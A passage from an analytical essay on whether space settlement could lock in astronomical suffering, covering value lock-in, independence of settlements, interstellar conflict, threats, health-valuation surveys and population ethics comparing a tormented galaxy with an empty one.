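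This shows that some state is likely to become permanent, but not that it will be a state of suffering. It also assumes that the stable states really are stable. Suppose that civilisation has a 0.1% chance per century of falling into a terrible state and, once there, a 1% chance per century of getting out. In the long run it would spend about 9% of its time in that state. That would be an enormous amount of suffering, but each period of it would eventually end. For the suffering to be permanent, the chance of getting out would have to be almost zero.

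The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the proposed mechanisms can achieve this. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 review of an earlier book by MacAskill, he points out that firms, cities and nations can already outlive any human, yet their values often change greatly. Software does not age as animals do, but it stops working properly unless somebody keeps repairing it. A world of immortals could also be full of competition. Hanson thinks MacAskill's argument depends on one power taking over the world. He sees only one route in the book that might lead there, a single AI quickly becoming far more capable than all of humanity, and he considers it unlikely.

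MacAskill partly answers this in a later essay. He argues that once AI speeds up its own development, even a small lead could soon become decisive, so a country or alliance might come to dominate without any sudden leap by a single machine. Lock-in could also happen without any single power taking over the world, if rivals bound themselves with a treaty that AI systems enforced on both sides, or if defence were easy enough for each to hold its own territory indefinitely. But the more independent governments there are, the less likely they are all to preserve the same cruelty, so this answer better explains how suffering could be locked in across a region than across a galaxy.

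Hanson also expects Earth's civilisation to meet alien competitors in about a billion years, so he thinks nothing could last forever. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman agree that aliens are what would most likely disrupt a stable society. Without aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. They are especially confident that one could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because a regime that wanted only stability could stop all growth and invention. Whether suffering lasts a billion years or forever may matter little when comparing it with extinction, unless something very good would follow the billion years.

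#### Copying errors and changing minds

A regime that relied on stored instructions would have to protect them from damage, which is fairly easy. If each bit of computer memory has a chance of about 1.5 in 100 billion of flipping on any given day, a single bit has only a 0.4% chance of surviving a billion years without a flip. But if the computer stores five copies of every bit and resets them all to the majority value once a day, an error lasts only if at least three copies flip on the same day. A petabyte (a million gigabytes) would then have about a 99.99% chance of surviving a billion years without a lasting error. The regime would still need spare copies elsewhere in case of earthquakes, and someone or something to replace old hardware.

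Error correction guarantees that a computer stores and processes information accurately, but not that an AI will draw the intended conclusions from what it learns. In a civilisation devoted to producing happiness, for example, an AI might find an apparently convincing argument that a new kind of mind would be twice as happy for the same energy. If a flaw that every AI shares makes the argument convincing, they may all approve it and fill the galaxy with something that is not happy at all. Having more copies check the argument would not help, because each would make the same mistake.

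Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman admit that they cannot identify and exclude every possible source of drift. They suggest presenting the evidence to many fresh copies of the original AI in different orders, and choosing a safe option whenever the copies disagree. A regime that feared drift enough could forbid philosophy, or any reasoning that might change its values. It isn't obvious how a censor would recognise such reasoning, since practical questions about new technology often turn into philosophical ones. A regime might avoid this problem by allowing no new technology, but it would then give up most of what it could have achieved.

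Drift in a regime's goals would probably end deliberate cruelty more readily than indifference. If a cruel regime's goals changed at random, the new ones would probably not require torture. But a regime that was indifferent to its animals could change its goals many times and remain indifferent.

#### Revolt and waste

Victims might also rebel, or sympathetic citizens might rebel on their behalf. A dominant regime could build loyal AI systems that far outnumbered potential rebels, and could assign one to watch each person. In 2022, renting computer chips with roughly the processing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expected the price to fall a great deal. They think much less surveillance would probably be enough, as long as the regime kept control of weapons and stopped people from escaping its reach. This argument assumes that the regime already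 has uncontested military power, so it has little bearing on the years in which a government is still seeking that power, when a revolt has the best chance.

Economic pressure seems a better reason for hope. Most suffering on farms and in workplaces is a by-product, and an advanced civilisation should be able to grow meat without animals and build workers that do not suffer. If these were cheaper, the suffering would end even if nobody cared about it. If they cost a little more, people who cared only slightly would still pay for them. By-product suffering would be permanent only if the methods that cause it remained the cheapest and nobody powerful cared, or if some law or tradition prevented the change.

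A ruler who tortures prisoners for revenge would not give it up to save energy, and one with the resources of a whole star would have plenty to spare. A settler who values wild nature would not try to engineer away the suffering of wild animals either. These two kinds of suffering are probably the most likely to last, although wildlife seems much more likely than torture to exist on a large scale, since many more people love nature than want to create a hell.

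### Where the point of no return might lie

The earliest event in space that might make suffering irreversible is the founding of the first self-sustaining colony on another planet. Once people on Mars no longer needed supplies from Earth, they could go on to settle other places whatever happened on Earth. But messages between the two planets take minutes and ships take months, so Earth could still trade with the colony, govern it or fight it. Founding a colony might make later expansion more likely without fixing how people would live.

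Another candidate is the first mission to another star. In June 2025, Stone reported that forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus gave a median date of 2248 for such a mission, with a 25% chance that it happens by 2116 and a 25% chance that it happens after 2500. Stone worries that the first mission could begin an expansion that nobody could stop, but he also gives a good reason to doubt this. An early ship would be slow, so a faster one sent later could overtake it. A ship travelling at 1% of the speed of light would take 400 years to reach a star four light years away. A ship that left 300 years later at 10% of the speed of light would arrive 60 years before it.

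Control would be lost only later, when many groups were moving outwards too fast for anyone to overtake them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman count this as lock-in if it makes coordination among everyone permanently impossible. Settlements would then remain independent, but each could still treat its inhabitants well or badly. Suffering would be irreversible only in the sense that no central authority could stop it everywhere.

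Superintelligence, or AI far more capable than humans, will probably come before either. When MacAskill wrote in August 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave AGI, on one definition, a 77% chance of arriving by 2045. AGI could then make interstellar travel possible much sooner than 2248. MacAskill estimates that sending small, very fast spacecraft to every star in the Milky Way and to other galaxies would take only as much energy as the Sun emits in minutes or hours. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade, so governments would face many hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession. If the events of the past century had happened ten times as fast, they write, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how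 to answer an ultimatum.

The decisive moment could come before the technology for permanent rule exists. MacAskill describes a government that can very probably stay in power for ten years. It uses that time to secure another 20, then those 20 to secure 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". He thinks the American founders might have achieved it, if the United States reaches superintelligence first and builds their liberal values into institutions that AI enforces.

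Longer terms in power would not be enough to make a state of suffering irreversible. If a government had a 10% chance of losing power in every period, it would have only about a 6% chance of surviving the roughly 27 periods needed to last a billion years. If that risk halved each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, its chance of lasting indefinitely would be about 81%. A regime therefore needs to reduce its risk of losing power faster than it extends the time it aims to last. The mechanisms of permanence might allow that, but past governments have not managed it for long.

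MacAskill expects the spread in how good or bad the future might be to shrink by about a third by 2100, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover, which would leave most of the uncertainty in place. A regime may also make its power permanent without making its cruelty permanent. Its prisoners have some hope of release if the ruler can still change his mind. They lose most of that hope if he alters himself so that he can never want to free them, or hands the prison over to machines that will not accept new orders.

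## How suffering could spread through a settled galaxy

A ruler who had made his cruelty permanent might still control only one star system among hundreds of millions. Stone thinks a settled galaxy would almost certainly contain at least one such place, because so many communities would each have a chance to create one. That could be true even if nearly everyone in the galaxy were happy. For suffering to fill the galaxy, it would have to spread from one system to others, or the same cause would have to produce it in most of them.

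### A small chance, repeated many times

Stone uses this argument for galaxy-ending disasters in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, and he has applied it to astronomical suffering in online discussions. The philosopher Torres argued similarly in a 2018 article against settling space that, with so many future beings, "someone somewhere would run" simulations whose inhabitants suffer immense agony. The astronomer Milan Ćirković quotes the passage in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019) and objects that Torres leaves out the happiness that simulations might also contain.

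Suppose each settlement has a probability p of creating astronomical suffering, and there are N settlements whose histories are independent. The chance that a given settlement avoids it is 1 − p, and the chance that they all do is (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one settlement creates astronomical suffering is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is one in a million, the results are as follows.

| Settlements | Chance of at least one hell | Expected number of hells |
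|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 1 million | 63% | 1 |
| 100 million | almost exactly 100% | 100 |

When p is small, the chance of at least one case depends almost entirely on p multiplied by N, the number of settlements. More time raises this chance in the same way as more settlements. If each settlement's chance is one in a million per century, a galaxy of only 1,000 settlements has a 63% chance of at least one case within 1,000 centuries.

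Stone first spoke of thousands of advanced colonies. He thought that if digital minds are possible, the chance that at least one colony would create trillions of suffering ones was near 100%. When a reader questioned his confidence, he compared the colonies to infinitely many chimpanzees at typewriters, one of which would write Shakespeare, and said there might be hundreds of millions of colonies. The reader answered that the difference between thousands and millions matters. If each colony has a one in 10,000 chance of producing a hell, the chance that at least one of a thousand colonies does so is only about 10%, but it rises to more than 99.9% if each has a one in 100 chance. Stone agreed, and said he would intuitively start to get very worried at roughly a thousand colonies.

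The comparison with chimpanzees is misleading because its conclusion depends on there being infinitely many of them. A hundred million chimpanzees typing all their lives would almost certainly not produce even "to be or not to be". Whether a hundred million settlements is a large number depends on the size of p, and nobody has good evidence about that.

Nobody has settled another star, so there is no record from which to estimate p, the chance that a given settlement produces suffering on this scale. Earth's history is a single case, and how it counts depends on which kind of suffering we are looking for. If nature reserves around one star are enough, as they are on the Earth-based definition, p might be one in ten, because many people love wild nature. If only a deliberately built and permanent hell counts, p could be one in a billion, and a hundred million settlements would have about a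 10% chance of producing at least one. Conditions in space might make p higher than Earth's history suggests. Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, expects strict policing within early settlements because the environment is so dangerous, although he doubts that the loss of liberty would itself be an s-risk.

The argument doesn't require p to be the same everywhere, because what matters is roughly the sum of the settlements' separate chances. But it does require the risk to persist. The mechanisms that could make a cruel regime permanent could also make a decent one permanent, so a settlement's risk might fall as its institutions become harder to change. Suppose the risk is one in a million in the first century and halves every century after that. The settlement's total risk over all time is then only about two in a million. A thousand such settlements would together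 have at most a 0.2% chance of producing a hell, however long they lasted.

Putting a best guess for p into the formula can also overstate the risk. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that p is one in a million and a 50% chance that it is one in a trillion. The average is about one in two million, which would make a hell almost certain among a hundred million settlements. But a hell is almost certain if p is one in a million and has only a 0.01% chance if p is one in a trillion, so this person should put the overall chance at about 50%. Adding more settlements does little to remove doubts that apply to all of them. For example, someone who is 90% sure that digital minds are possible in principle should never put the chance of digital suffering above 90%, however many settlements there are.

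### Are the settlements independent?

Distance is the main reason to think that settlements would develop independently. Gottlieb cites Kohler's analysis of the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires, which suggests that a government can function only if messages reach its edge within about three months and armies within about six. Mars is well inside those limits, but Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, is 4.2 light years away, so a message there would take about 17 times the three-month limit. Ćirković, however, thinks delays of years or decades would be comparable to those in ancient empires, especially if people lived much longer, and expects serious separation only when delays reach thousands of years. Kohler's limits at least come from real empires, but those empires had no machines that could enforce the same orders everywhere without waiting for messages.

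Settlements that don't control each other could still have similar histories. If they all used copies of the same AI system to run their economies, a flaw that led one copy to create suffering might affect them all. In the extreme case, either every settlement becomes a hell or none does. With p at one in a million and a hundred million settlements, there would then be a one-in-a-million chance that all of them become hells, whereas independent settlements would almost certainly include about a hundred hells. The expected number of hells is 100 in both cases.

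Moral agreement could also make settlements alike. Stone now regards it as one of the strongest reasons to worry less about galaxy-ending disasters, since civilisations that come to agree on what matters are unlikely to risk destroying everything. The same reasoning applies to suffering if they agree that suffering is bad. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue that most people are unlikely to converge on the correct moral view and be motivated to act on it. Preventing hells requires much less agreement, because people who disagree about the best kind of life can still agree that torture is terrible.

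But agreement may not be enough. Tomasik (2011) points out in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* that many brilliant people know how much suffering meat causes and eat it anyway. A superintelligence might likewise know the moral truth, if there is one, and not care. Even if 99.99% of a hundred million settlements came to care about suffering, 10,000 would not.

Ćirković adds that even a large number of settlements may not try every possible way of life. He compares an AI that maximises paperclips with one that maximises spaceships. If they started with equal resources, the spaceship maker would win any conflict and spread its values through the universe, so paperclip making would die out. This is a good reason not to assume that every strange cruelty will occur somewhere. But such competition favours whatever values help their holders expand, which may not include kindness.

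### From one hell to a galaxy of hells

If each settlement's fate is independent of the others, a galaxy full of suffering is extremely unlikely. Suppose each settlement had a 50% chance of becoming a hell, which is far higher than anyone would guess for deliberate cruelty. With only 100 settlements, the chance that at least 80 would become hells is less than one in a billion. The more settlements there are, the closer the proportion of hells is likely to be to the chance for each settlement. If that chance were one in a million, a hundred million settlements would probably include about a hundred hells. Stone's argument from many independent settlements therefore supports the claim that there will be a hell somewhere, but counts against his worst scenario, in which civilisation as a whole is locked into suffering.

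A hell that spreads would be much more dangerous. Stone quotes the science fiction writer Charlie Stross, who imagines a malicious civilisation releasing a single self-replicating probe that builds lasers and destroys every technological civilisation it finds. Stross writes, "It only has to happen once". The formula also applies to spreading suffering, but p is now the chance that a settlement both creates suffering and spreads it through the galaxy, which must be smaller than the chance that it creates suffering at home.

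Suffering is also harder to spread than death. A machine that kills can destroy a planet and move on, and a vacuum collapse needs no maintenance. A machine that creates suffering has to keep its victims alive, supply them with energy, and protect itself from anyone who wants to stop it, perhaps for billions of years. Some of the disasters Stone lists could therefore empty a galaxy but would not help someone fill it with suffering.

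Suffering might spread through a galaxy most easily if a single regime controlled the first wave of settlement, because it could send the same laws and machines to every star without having to conquer anybody. The cumulative argument would not apply, since only one regime could go wrong. The chance of a galaxy filled with suffering would be the chance that this regime was cruel and stayed that way.

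Settlements that started out free could also inherit suffering from their founders. Suppose two neighbouring communities are expanding into empty space. One uses digital workers who suffer, which helps it double its number of settlements every 100 years. The other uses workers who do not suffer, and takes 110 years to double. If each starts with one settlement, then after 2,000 years the first has about a million and the second about 300,000. A small economic advantage could make suffering common even if nobody wanted it or fought a war.

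This calculation assumes that suffering makes workers more productive, which may be false. Tomasik worries that the algorithms most useful for large computations might resemble the processes behind pain in our brains. He calls these "suffering subroutines" and thinks their users might care more about profit and power than pity. Gottlieb is more hopeful about farming, because keeping cows in a space colony would be impractical and settlers would have a strong reason to grow meat without animals. That makes factory farms in space less likely, but leaves open whether painless digital workers would be cheaper than suffering ones.

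Settlers could spread suffering by seeding other planets with life. Tomasik quotes the writer Marshall Savage, who wanted humanity to carry life from star to star so that "forests will spring up in once sterile places". Small capsules that start life on a planet would be easier to send than probes that relieve the suffering of animals already there. A single settlement keen to spread life could aim capsules at millions of uninhabited, undefended planets. However, if the capsules held only microbes, animals might take billions of years to evolve, as they did on Earth. Tomasik writes that faster ways of making planets habitable for animals would still take at least thousands of years, whereas he expected human-level digital intelligence within a few hundred. He also notes that life on planets uses only a tiny fraction of its star's energy. A civilisation that used much more of that energy for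 computing could create far more suffering than a biosphere, unless very few of its computations involved suffering.

### Attack and defence

Once other people have settled most of the stars, a cruel regime can expand only by conquest. How easy that is depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. Millidge thinks defenders would have the advantage in wars between galaxies, and Ćirković thinks they would have an overwhelming one between stars too. Defenders could gather their forces at home, while attackers would have to bring everything with them. If the defenders were losing, they could destroy whatever the attackers had come for, apart from the star itself. Anyone who wanted a star's energy or matter could find billions of undefended stars elsewhere.

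In his 2025 essay, Stone argued that attackers would have the advantage. He wrote that the world's countries took thousands of years to build, but nuclear weapons could destroy any of them within an hour. He gave a 75% probability that self-replicating machines could end a galactic civilisation. By 2026 he thought that fundamental physics probably favours defenders, although he still found it hard to say by how much. He also thought that people might easily defend themselves against self-replicating machines, unless someone released them in uninhabited space and they had time to grow more powerful.

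Ćirković's calculation of the energy needed to destroy a galaxy is a weaker objection. To pull all the Milky Way's stars apart, a weapon would have to release about 6 × 10^50 joules, the energy contained in the mass of more than 3,000 Suns. But killing the people who live around those stars doesn't require scattering the stars, and a self-replicating machine could kill them one planet at a time.

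If defenders had the advantage, a cruel settlement would find it hard to conquer others, so the suffering would stay local, though the victims would also be hard to rescue. Even if attackers had the advantage, a conqueror who wanted living victims would need to capture settlements more or less intact, which is harder than destroying them.

Torres argued that war would be the main source of suffering, an argument the philosopher John Danaher sets out in *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2018). To keep the peace, a settled galaxy would need what Thomas Hobbes called a Leviathan, a power strong enough to make everyone obey common rules. Torres thought nobody could create one, because settlers would evolve into different species, live too far apart to share institutions, and develop weapons too powerful for deterrence to work reliably. Settling space would therefore risk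 a catastrophic war, so Torres concluded that any delay would be immensely desirable.

Danaher replies that isolation should make war less likely. People fight mostly over scarce resources and out of fear of neighbours who might take them, and settlers 200 light years apart would have little reason for either. He also objects to giving up space settlement over a mere possibility. Ćirković claims more broadly that aggression is a product of natural selection and that beings who no longer evolve that way will probably leave it behind. Even if he is right, digital workers and farm animals could still suffer, because their owners could ignore their suffering without being aggressive.

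An ideology could spread between settlements more easily than an army. *The Precipice*, quoted in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, lists tyranny, war and permanently locked-in bad values among the risks that are correlated across planets, meaning that if they affect one planet they are somewhat more likely to affect others. Harmful ideas and software could travel at the speed of light, but somebody would have to receive them. Ćirković expects future civilisations to become much better at resisting bad ideas, just as people have become better at defending against computer viruses. Settlements could also stop listening to one another, but they would lose whatever they might have learned.

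Ćirković thinks trying to keep everyone alike would be more dangerous than letting them differ. He blames the wars of religion, the Holocaust and Stalin's purges on attempts to impose uniformity. Differences between settlements make it more likely that at least one will become a hell, but much less likely that all will. A single authority that kept order everywhere could prevent hells in individual settlements, but if it went wrong, it would be the most obvious means of creating a galaxy-wide one.

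### Suffering as a threat

People could also create suffering as a bargaining tactic. Moorhouse and MacAskill are fairly hopeful about trade between groups with different values. For example, a minority who cared about digital minds could pay everyone else to treat those minds well, possibly at very little cost. But they also describe "the problem of threats". Suppose Bob cares deeply about animals and Alice does not. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Whether Bob gives in or refuses, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice.

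A threat causes suffering directly only if somebody carries it out. Alice would rather Bob gave in, but she may carry out her threat to show that she is serious, or because she committed herself in advance and misjudged him. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligence to make unbreakable contracts possible, which would help people who want to trade but do not trust each other. The same technology might let Alice make a threat that she could not back out of.

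Carrying out even a few threats could do great damage, because whoever makes a threat chooses what the victim will hate most. Suppose a civilisation uses 1% of its resources to carry out threats and 99% to create good lives. The suffering would cancel out the good if, for the same resources, it were 99 times as bad as the good lives are good. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) estimates that bad things such as suffering should count for roughly four to ten times as much as good things such as happiness. If suffering counts for ten times as much, and the same resources produce as much suffering as happiness, threats would have to use about 9% of resources to cancel out the good. They might need much less if intense suffering takes fewer resources to produce than intense happiness.

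Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that threats could make a future worse than extinction. They give no probability and admit that they have not studied the subject in much depth. Little public writing exists on it, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them. They also doubt that every group would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would be stable. Distance should make threats less useful. Someone who threatened a person 100 light years away would have to wait 200 years for an answer, and the person threatened might find it hard to check whether the threat had been carried out.

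### Published estimates

Tomasik estimates a chance of about 70% that settling space would cause more suffering than it prevents. He counts only suffering, so this is not an estimate of the chance that the future will be bad overall. He reached the figure by judgement. For most ways settlers might reduce suffering, he found an opposite effect that seemed at least as strong. For example, they might rescue wild animals on other planets, but nobody knows whether such animals exist, and settlers could also spread Earth's animals to planets that have none.

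More people almost always means more suffering, but one of Tomasik's main reasons for not giving a higher figure is that aliens might settle the same space if humans do not. Suppose that aliens would cause 1 unit of suffering and compassionate humans only 0.5, but that there is a 50% chance that compassionate people lose control of human expansion, in which case it also causes 1 unit. Human settlement then causes 0.75 units on average, so it reduces suffering only if the chance that aliens would otherwise take the space is above 75%. Tomasik thinks it would be hard to be that confident.

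Estimates that include happiness are less pessimistic. A participant in another online discussion put the chance that settlement shaped by human values would create more suffering than happiness at slightly below 50%, mainly because it is unclear whether a random collection of minds would contain more suffering or more happiness. Gottlieb gives no probability but tentatively concludes that we should settle space. He considers a case in which 10 billion people live on Earth much as they do today, 2 billion on Venus have chronic breathing problems, and 500,000 on Mars are even worse off. If the lives on Venus and Mars are worth living, he thinks this future would be better, under most reasonable moral theories, than one in which nobody had left Earth.

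Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) argue in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* that humanity's survival is good in expectation. They also argue that nearly all the expected value or disvalue of a future with humanity comes from scenarios in which our descendants settle space. MacAskill expects people to create bad things less often than they miss chances to create good ones, but he is far from certain that preventing s-risks should have lower priority.

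None of these figures is the probability that suffering will permanently fill most of a galaxy. One could estimate that by multiplying three probabilities. If there is a 30% chance that one power, or one design of AI, shapes nearly all settlements, a 2% chance that it then fills them with suffering, and a 50% chance that this becomes permanent, the result is 0.3%. These inputs are only illustrative, and a tenfold change in any of them changes the result tenfold. Stone's argument depends mostly on the number of settlements, which this calculation does not use.

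## Comparing a galaxy of suffering with an empty one

Suppose that suffering did permanently fill a galaxy, so that nearly every life in it was miserable. The argument that this would be worse than an empty galaxy has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some lives fall below the zero level.
2. An empty galaxy contains no welfare, so its value is zero.
3. Adding a life below the zero level always makes things worse.
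4. Therefore a galaxy of such lives is worse than an empty one, and the more of them there are, the worse it is.

Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, finds it extremely plausible that adding a bad life always makes things worse, and calls this the negative mere addition principle. The argument relies mainly on it. Adding one miserable life to an empty galaxy makes it worse, and adding a second makes it worse again. Since every addition makes things worse, a galaxy with a trillion miserable lives is worse than an empty one, and we can conclude this without adding up welfare or even assigning a number to the empty galaxy. A galaxy of suffering is also worse the longer it lasts, because more miserable people will live in it.

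People who judge a population by its average welfare have to reject this principle. If everyone's welfare is −10 and one more person is added at −1, the average rises, so on their view the galaxy has improved, even though the newcomer is miserable and nobody else is better off. The average view also assigns no value to an empty galaxy, because calculating the average would mean dividing by zero, so its defenders would need another way to compare an empty galaxy with one full of suffering.

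### Are any lives worse than nothing?

Health economists have asked thousands of people whether some states of health are worse than being dead. They use a questionnaire called the EQ-5D, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The newer version offers five answers for each, from no problems to the most severe, which makes 3,125 possible states. Researchers give every state a number. In NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026), 0 is being dead and 1 is perfect health. NICE uses these numbers to compare treatments when it advises the health service in England on which are worth paying for.

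Interviewers get the numbers by asking people to give up imaginary years of life. *Estimating an EQ-5D-3L Value Set for Romania Using Time Trade-Off* describes the usual method. If someone thinks seven years in full health are as good as ten years in a worse state, that state gets a value of 0.7. If someone would rather be dead than live in the state, the interviewer instead asks them to choose between a short healthy life and a longer life of ten healthy years followed by ten in the bad state. Suppose they think four healthy years are as good as the longer life. They have given up six healthy years to avoid the ten bad ones, so the value is (4 − 10) / 10 = −0.6.

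*A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan, 2026) reports interviews with 1,200 adults across the UK, each of whom valued ten health states. The worst state, with the most severe problems in all five areas, had a value of −0.567. At that value, ten years in that state would cancel out more than five and a half years of perfect health.

Other surveys also found states worse than death, but the share of states varies. *EQ-5D-5L measurement properties are superior to EQ-5D-3L across the continuum of health* gives 19.8% for the newer US survey. *Valuing health‐related quality of life* gives only 5.1% for England, compared with 34.6% in the UK values from the 1990s. Independent reviewers later raised concerns about the English data, and NICE advised against using it. Few people are in these states. Cheng, Li and Thakumar (2026), in *EQ-5D population norms for England*, applied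 the new UK values to 7,169 adults' answers from 2017, and 1.2% of the adults scored below zero. The survey left out people in institutions such as care homes, where severe ill health is presumably more common.

The members of the public who set these values were mostly imagining what the states would be like. Schneider (2021), in *The QALY is ableist*, objects that patients usually consider their own lives well worth living. Some of the public would agree. In *A new method for valuing health*, researchers asked 76 people to choose between dying immediately and living for ten years in various states of ill health. Eighteen never chose death, and 14 of those could think of no health problem bad enough to make them choose it.

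The surveys are also better at showing whether a state is worse than death than how much worse it is. Nobody can give up more than the ten healthy years on offer, so the lowest value anyone can express is −1, even for torture. Earlier studies had found that the average negative value hardly changed as states became more severe, which made the method look unreliable. Roudijk, Donders and Stalmeier (2022), in *A threshold explanation for the lack of variation*, attribute this instead to differences in how severe a state has to be before people think it worse than death. Each increase in severity therefore adds people whose values are only just below zero, which keeps the average from falling much.

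A life can include a state worse than death and still be worth living. Someone who has 70 good years and a terrible final one may wish that year would end sooner and still be glad to have been born. A life falls below the zero level only if the bad outweighs the good over the whole life.

However, the premise requires only that some possible lives are that bad. Pummer (2024), in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, imagines creating a man called Zeke, whose life would contain 60 years of suffering and no happiness. Even someone who cannot think of an illness worse than death might agree that Zeke's life would be worse than no life at all.

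It is harder to know whether the inhabitants of a particular galaxy would be in Zeke's position. Workers designed to stay loyal despite constant pain might say they were glad to be alive. If welfare depends on how experiences feel, they would be wrong about their own lives, but if it depends on getting what one wants, they might be right. A galaxy of lives just above the zero level would also be dismal, but this argument gives no reason to think it worse than an empty one.

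### Comparing a life with no life at all

Many philosophers have denied that existing can be better or worse for a person than never existing. Jan Narveson asked whom we would be comparing a happy newborn with, since the child was not less happy before it existed. John Broome argues more formally that if it is better for a person to live than never to have lived, then never living would have been worse for her. But if she had never lived, there would have been no "her" for it to be worse for. The same argument applies in reverse to miserable lives, so if it works, never existing cannot be better for Zeke.

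This threatens the ranking of the two galaxies only if we also assume that an outcome must be better *for* somebody to be better than another. On that assumption, if nobody would live in both galaxies, the empty one would not be better, because it would be better for nobody.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *The Value of Existence*, use an example to show that this combination of views has a consequence that is hard to accept. Suppose we can give everyone in the future either an excellent life or a hellish one. Our choice also determines who will be born, so no future person would exist in both outcomes, and people alive now will be equally well off either way. On these views, the outcome with excellent lives is not better for anybody than the one with hellish lives, so we would have to conclude that it is not better.

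Most philosophers avoid this conclusion by denying that a better outcome has to be better for somebody. Broome is one of them, so his argument about existence gives him no reason to doubt that an empty galaxy is better than one full of suffering.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz think the assumption is still attractive and reject Broome's argument instead. They argue that one thing can be better for Zeke than another only if Zeke exists. If he does exist, never existing is better for him than the life he has. It does not follow that never existing would have been better for him if he had never existed, because then there would have been no Zeke. They suggest imagining a guardian angel who cares only about him. The angel would prefer that he never exist rather than live in misery, and wouldn't have to work out how happy he would be if he didn't exist. Melinda Roberts gives people who don't exist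 a welfare level of zero, but Arrhenius and Rabinowicz call this nonsensical, because someone who doesn't exist can't have any level of well-being.

Another objection is that Zeke cannot both exist and not exist, so there are never two events to compare. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reply that most comparisons of value are between things that cannot both happen. A country cannot be at war and at peace on the same day, but we can still say that peace would be better.

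These problems don't arise for people who are already alive. The members of a civilisation in torment exist whether or not it ends tomorrow, and an early end could be better for them, just as death can be better for a patient in agony.

### The wrong of creating miserable people

Many people think we have no duty to create happy people but do have a duty not to create miserable ones, a pair of views philosophers call the procreation asymmetry. Pummer explains it by asking who would have a complaint. Suppose pressing a button would create Eve, who would have 60 years of happiness and no suffering. If we don't press it, Eve never exists, so she has no complaint. If we create Zeke, whose life is miserable, he exists and has good reason to complain. So someone who judges acts only by how they affect particular people can still condemn creating a galaxy of people like Zeke.

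On Pummer's view, we also have a reason not to *allow* miserable lives to come into existence, although it may be weaker than the reason not to create them. This reason would apply to a peaceful settlement that could stop a cruel one from filling empty planets with victims.

Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, note that the asymmetry has been surprisingly difficult to defend. If the misery in a life is a reason not to create it, it is hard to see why the happiness in a life is not a reason to create it. But this difficulty mostly concerns happy lives. A total utilitarian, who rejects the asymmetry, thinks we should create Eve if doing so leaves no one worse off, and agrees with everyone else that we should not create Zeke. The dispute about Eve therefore makes little difference to how we judge a galaxy with hardly any happy lives.

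Pummer's view is about which acts are wrong, not which outcomes are better. Someone who accepts it can condemn creating a galaxy of suffering without saying that the galaxy is worse than an empty one. The view also barely applies to suffering that nobody could prevent, such as that of animals on a planet no spacecraft can reach. Under the negative mere addition principle, that suffering would still make the galaxy worse.

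### Survival as a value in itself

An empty galaxy might lack something valuable besides happiness. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes "equivalence views", on which extinction is bad only because of how it happens, from "further-loss views", on which it is also bad because of what it takes away. A painless extinction would not be bad on an equivalence view, so only someone who holds a further-loss view might see a loss to weigh against the suffering.

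Frick (2020), in *On the survival of humanity*, considers the idea that we should sustain humanity because it has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake, as a natural wonder might be. On this view, humanity's survival would be worth something even if it added no happy lives. Suppose the suffering in a galaxy of torment has a value of −100 and humanity's survival is worth +30. The total is −70, which is still worse than an empty galaxy. If survival were worth +150, the tormented galaxy would be better. But suffering increases with the number of victims and the time it lasts, whereas the value of mere survival presumably does not. With twice as many victims, the total would be −50 even if survival were worth +150. To avoid this result, someone would have to say that no amount of torment could outweigh survival.

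A tormented humanity would probably also lose the value that Frick has in mind. The paper *'Humanity'* suggests that most people think of humanity as something like a corporate body that is independent of its members, rather than simply as all living humans. An orchestra does not survive just because its players are still alive in separate prison cells. If humanity is valuable because of its art, science and love, torment that destroyed all of these would destroy that value even if people survived.

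In Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, Samuel Scheffler argues that if humanity were about to disappear, people alive now could lose their ability to treat other things as mattering far more than their own deaths. A scientist might see little point in research that will take a century if nobody will be there to finish it. But she would hardly find it more worthwhile if she learned that her successors would be in agony. The harm Scheffler describes also falls mainly on the people who see extinction coming, and they would be few compared with the victims in a galaxy of suffering that lasted a billion years.

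Toby Handfield argues that the main reasons to prolong the species are partial: they come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. He expects impartial reasons to eventually favour ending it, and our descendants may then face a tragic conflict between the two kinds of reason. A parent in a doomed civilisation might have strong reasons to want her family to continue, even if an outsider would judge that the civilisation should end. Mogensen also points out that we may have powerful reasons to conserve humanity that do not depend on which populations are better. These could all be good reasons not to cause extinction, but they would not make the galaxy of torment the better outcome.

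### What extinction leaves behind

An empty galaxy has a value of zero only if it stays empty. MacAskill, writing for Forethought, doubts that human extinction would leave our part of the universe uninhabited. If most other mammals survived, he thinks it more than 50% likely that another species would develop intelligence and technology and rebuild civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years that Earth will remain habitable. Even if all life on Earth died out, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle our region at around 50%. If we treat both figures as exactly 50% and independent, the region has only a 25% chance of staying empty, so extinction would probably change who lived here rather than leave the region uninhabited.

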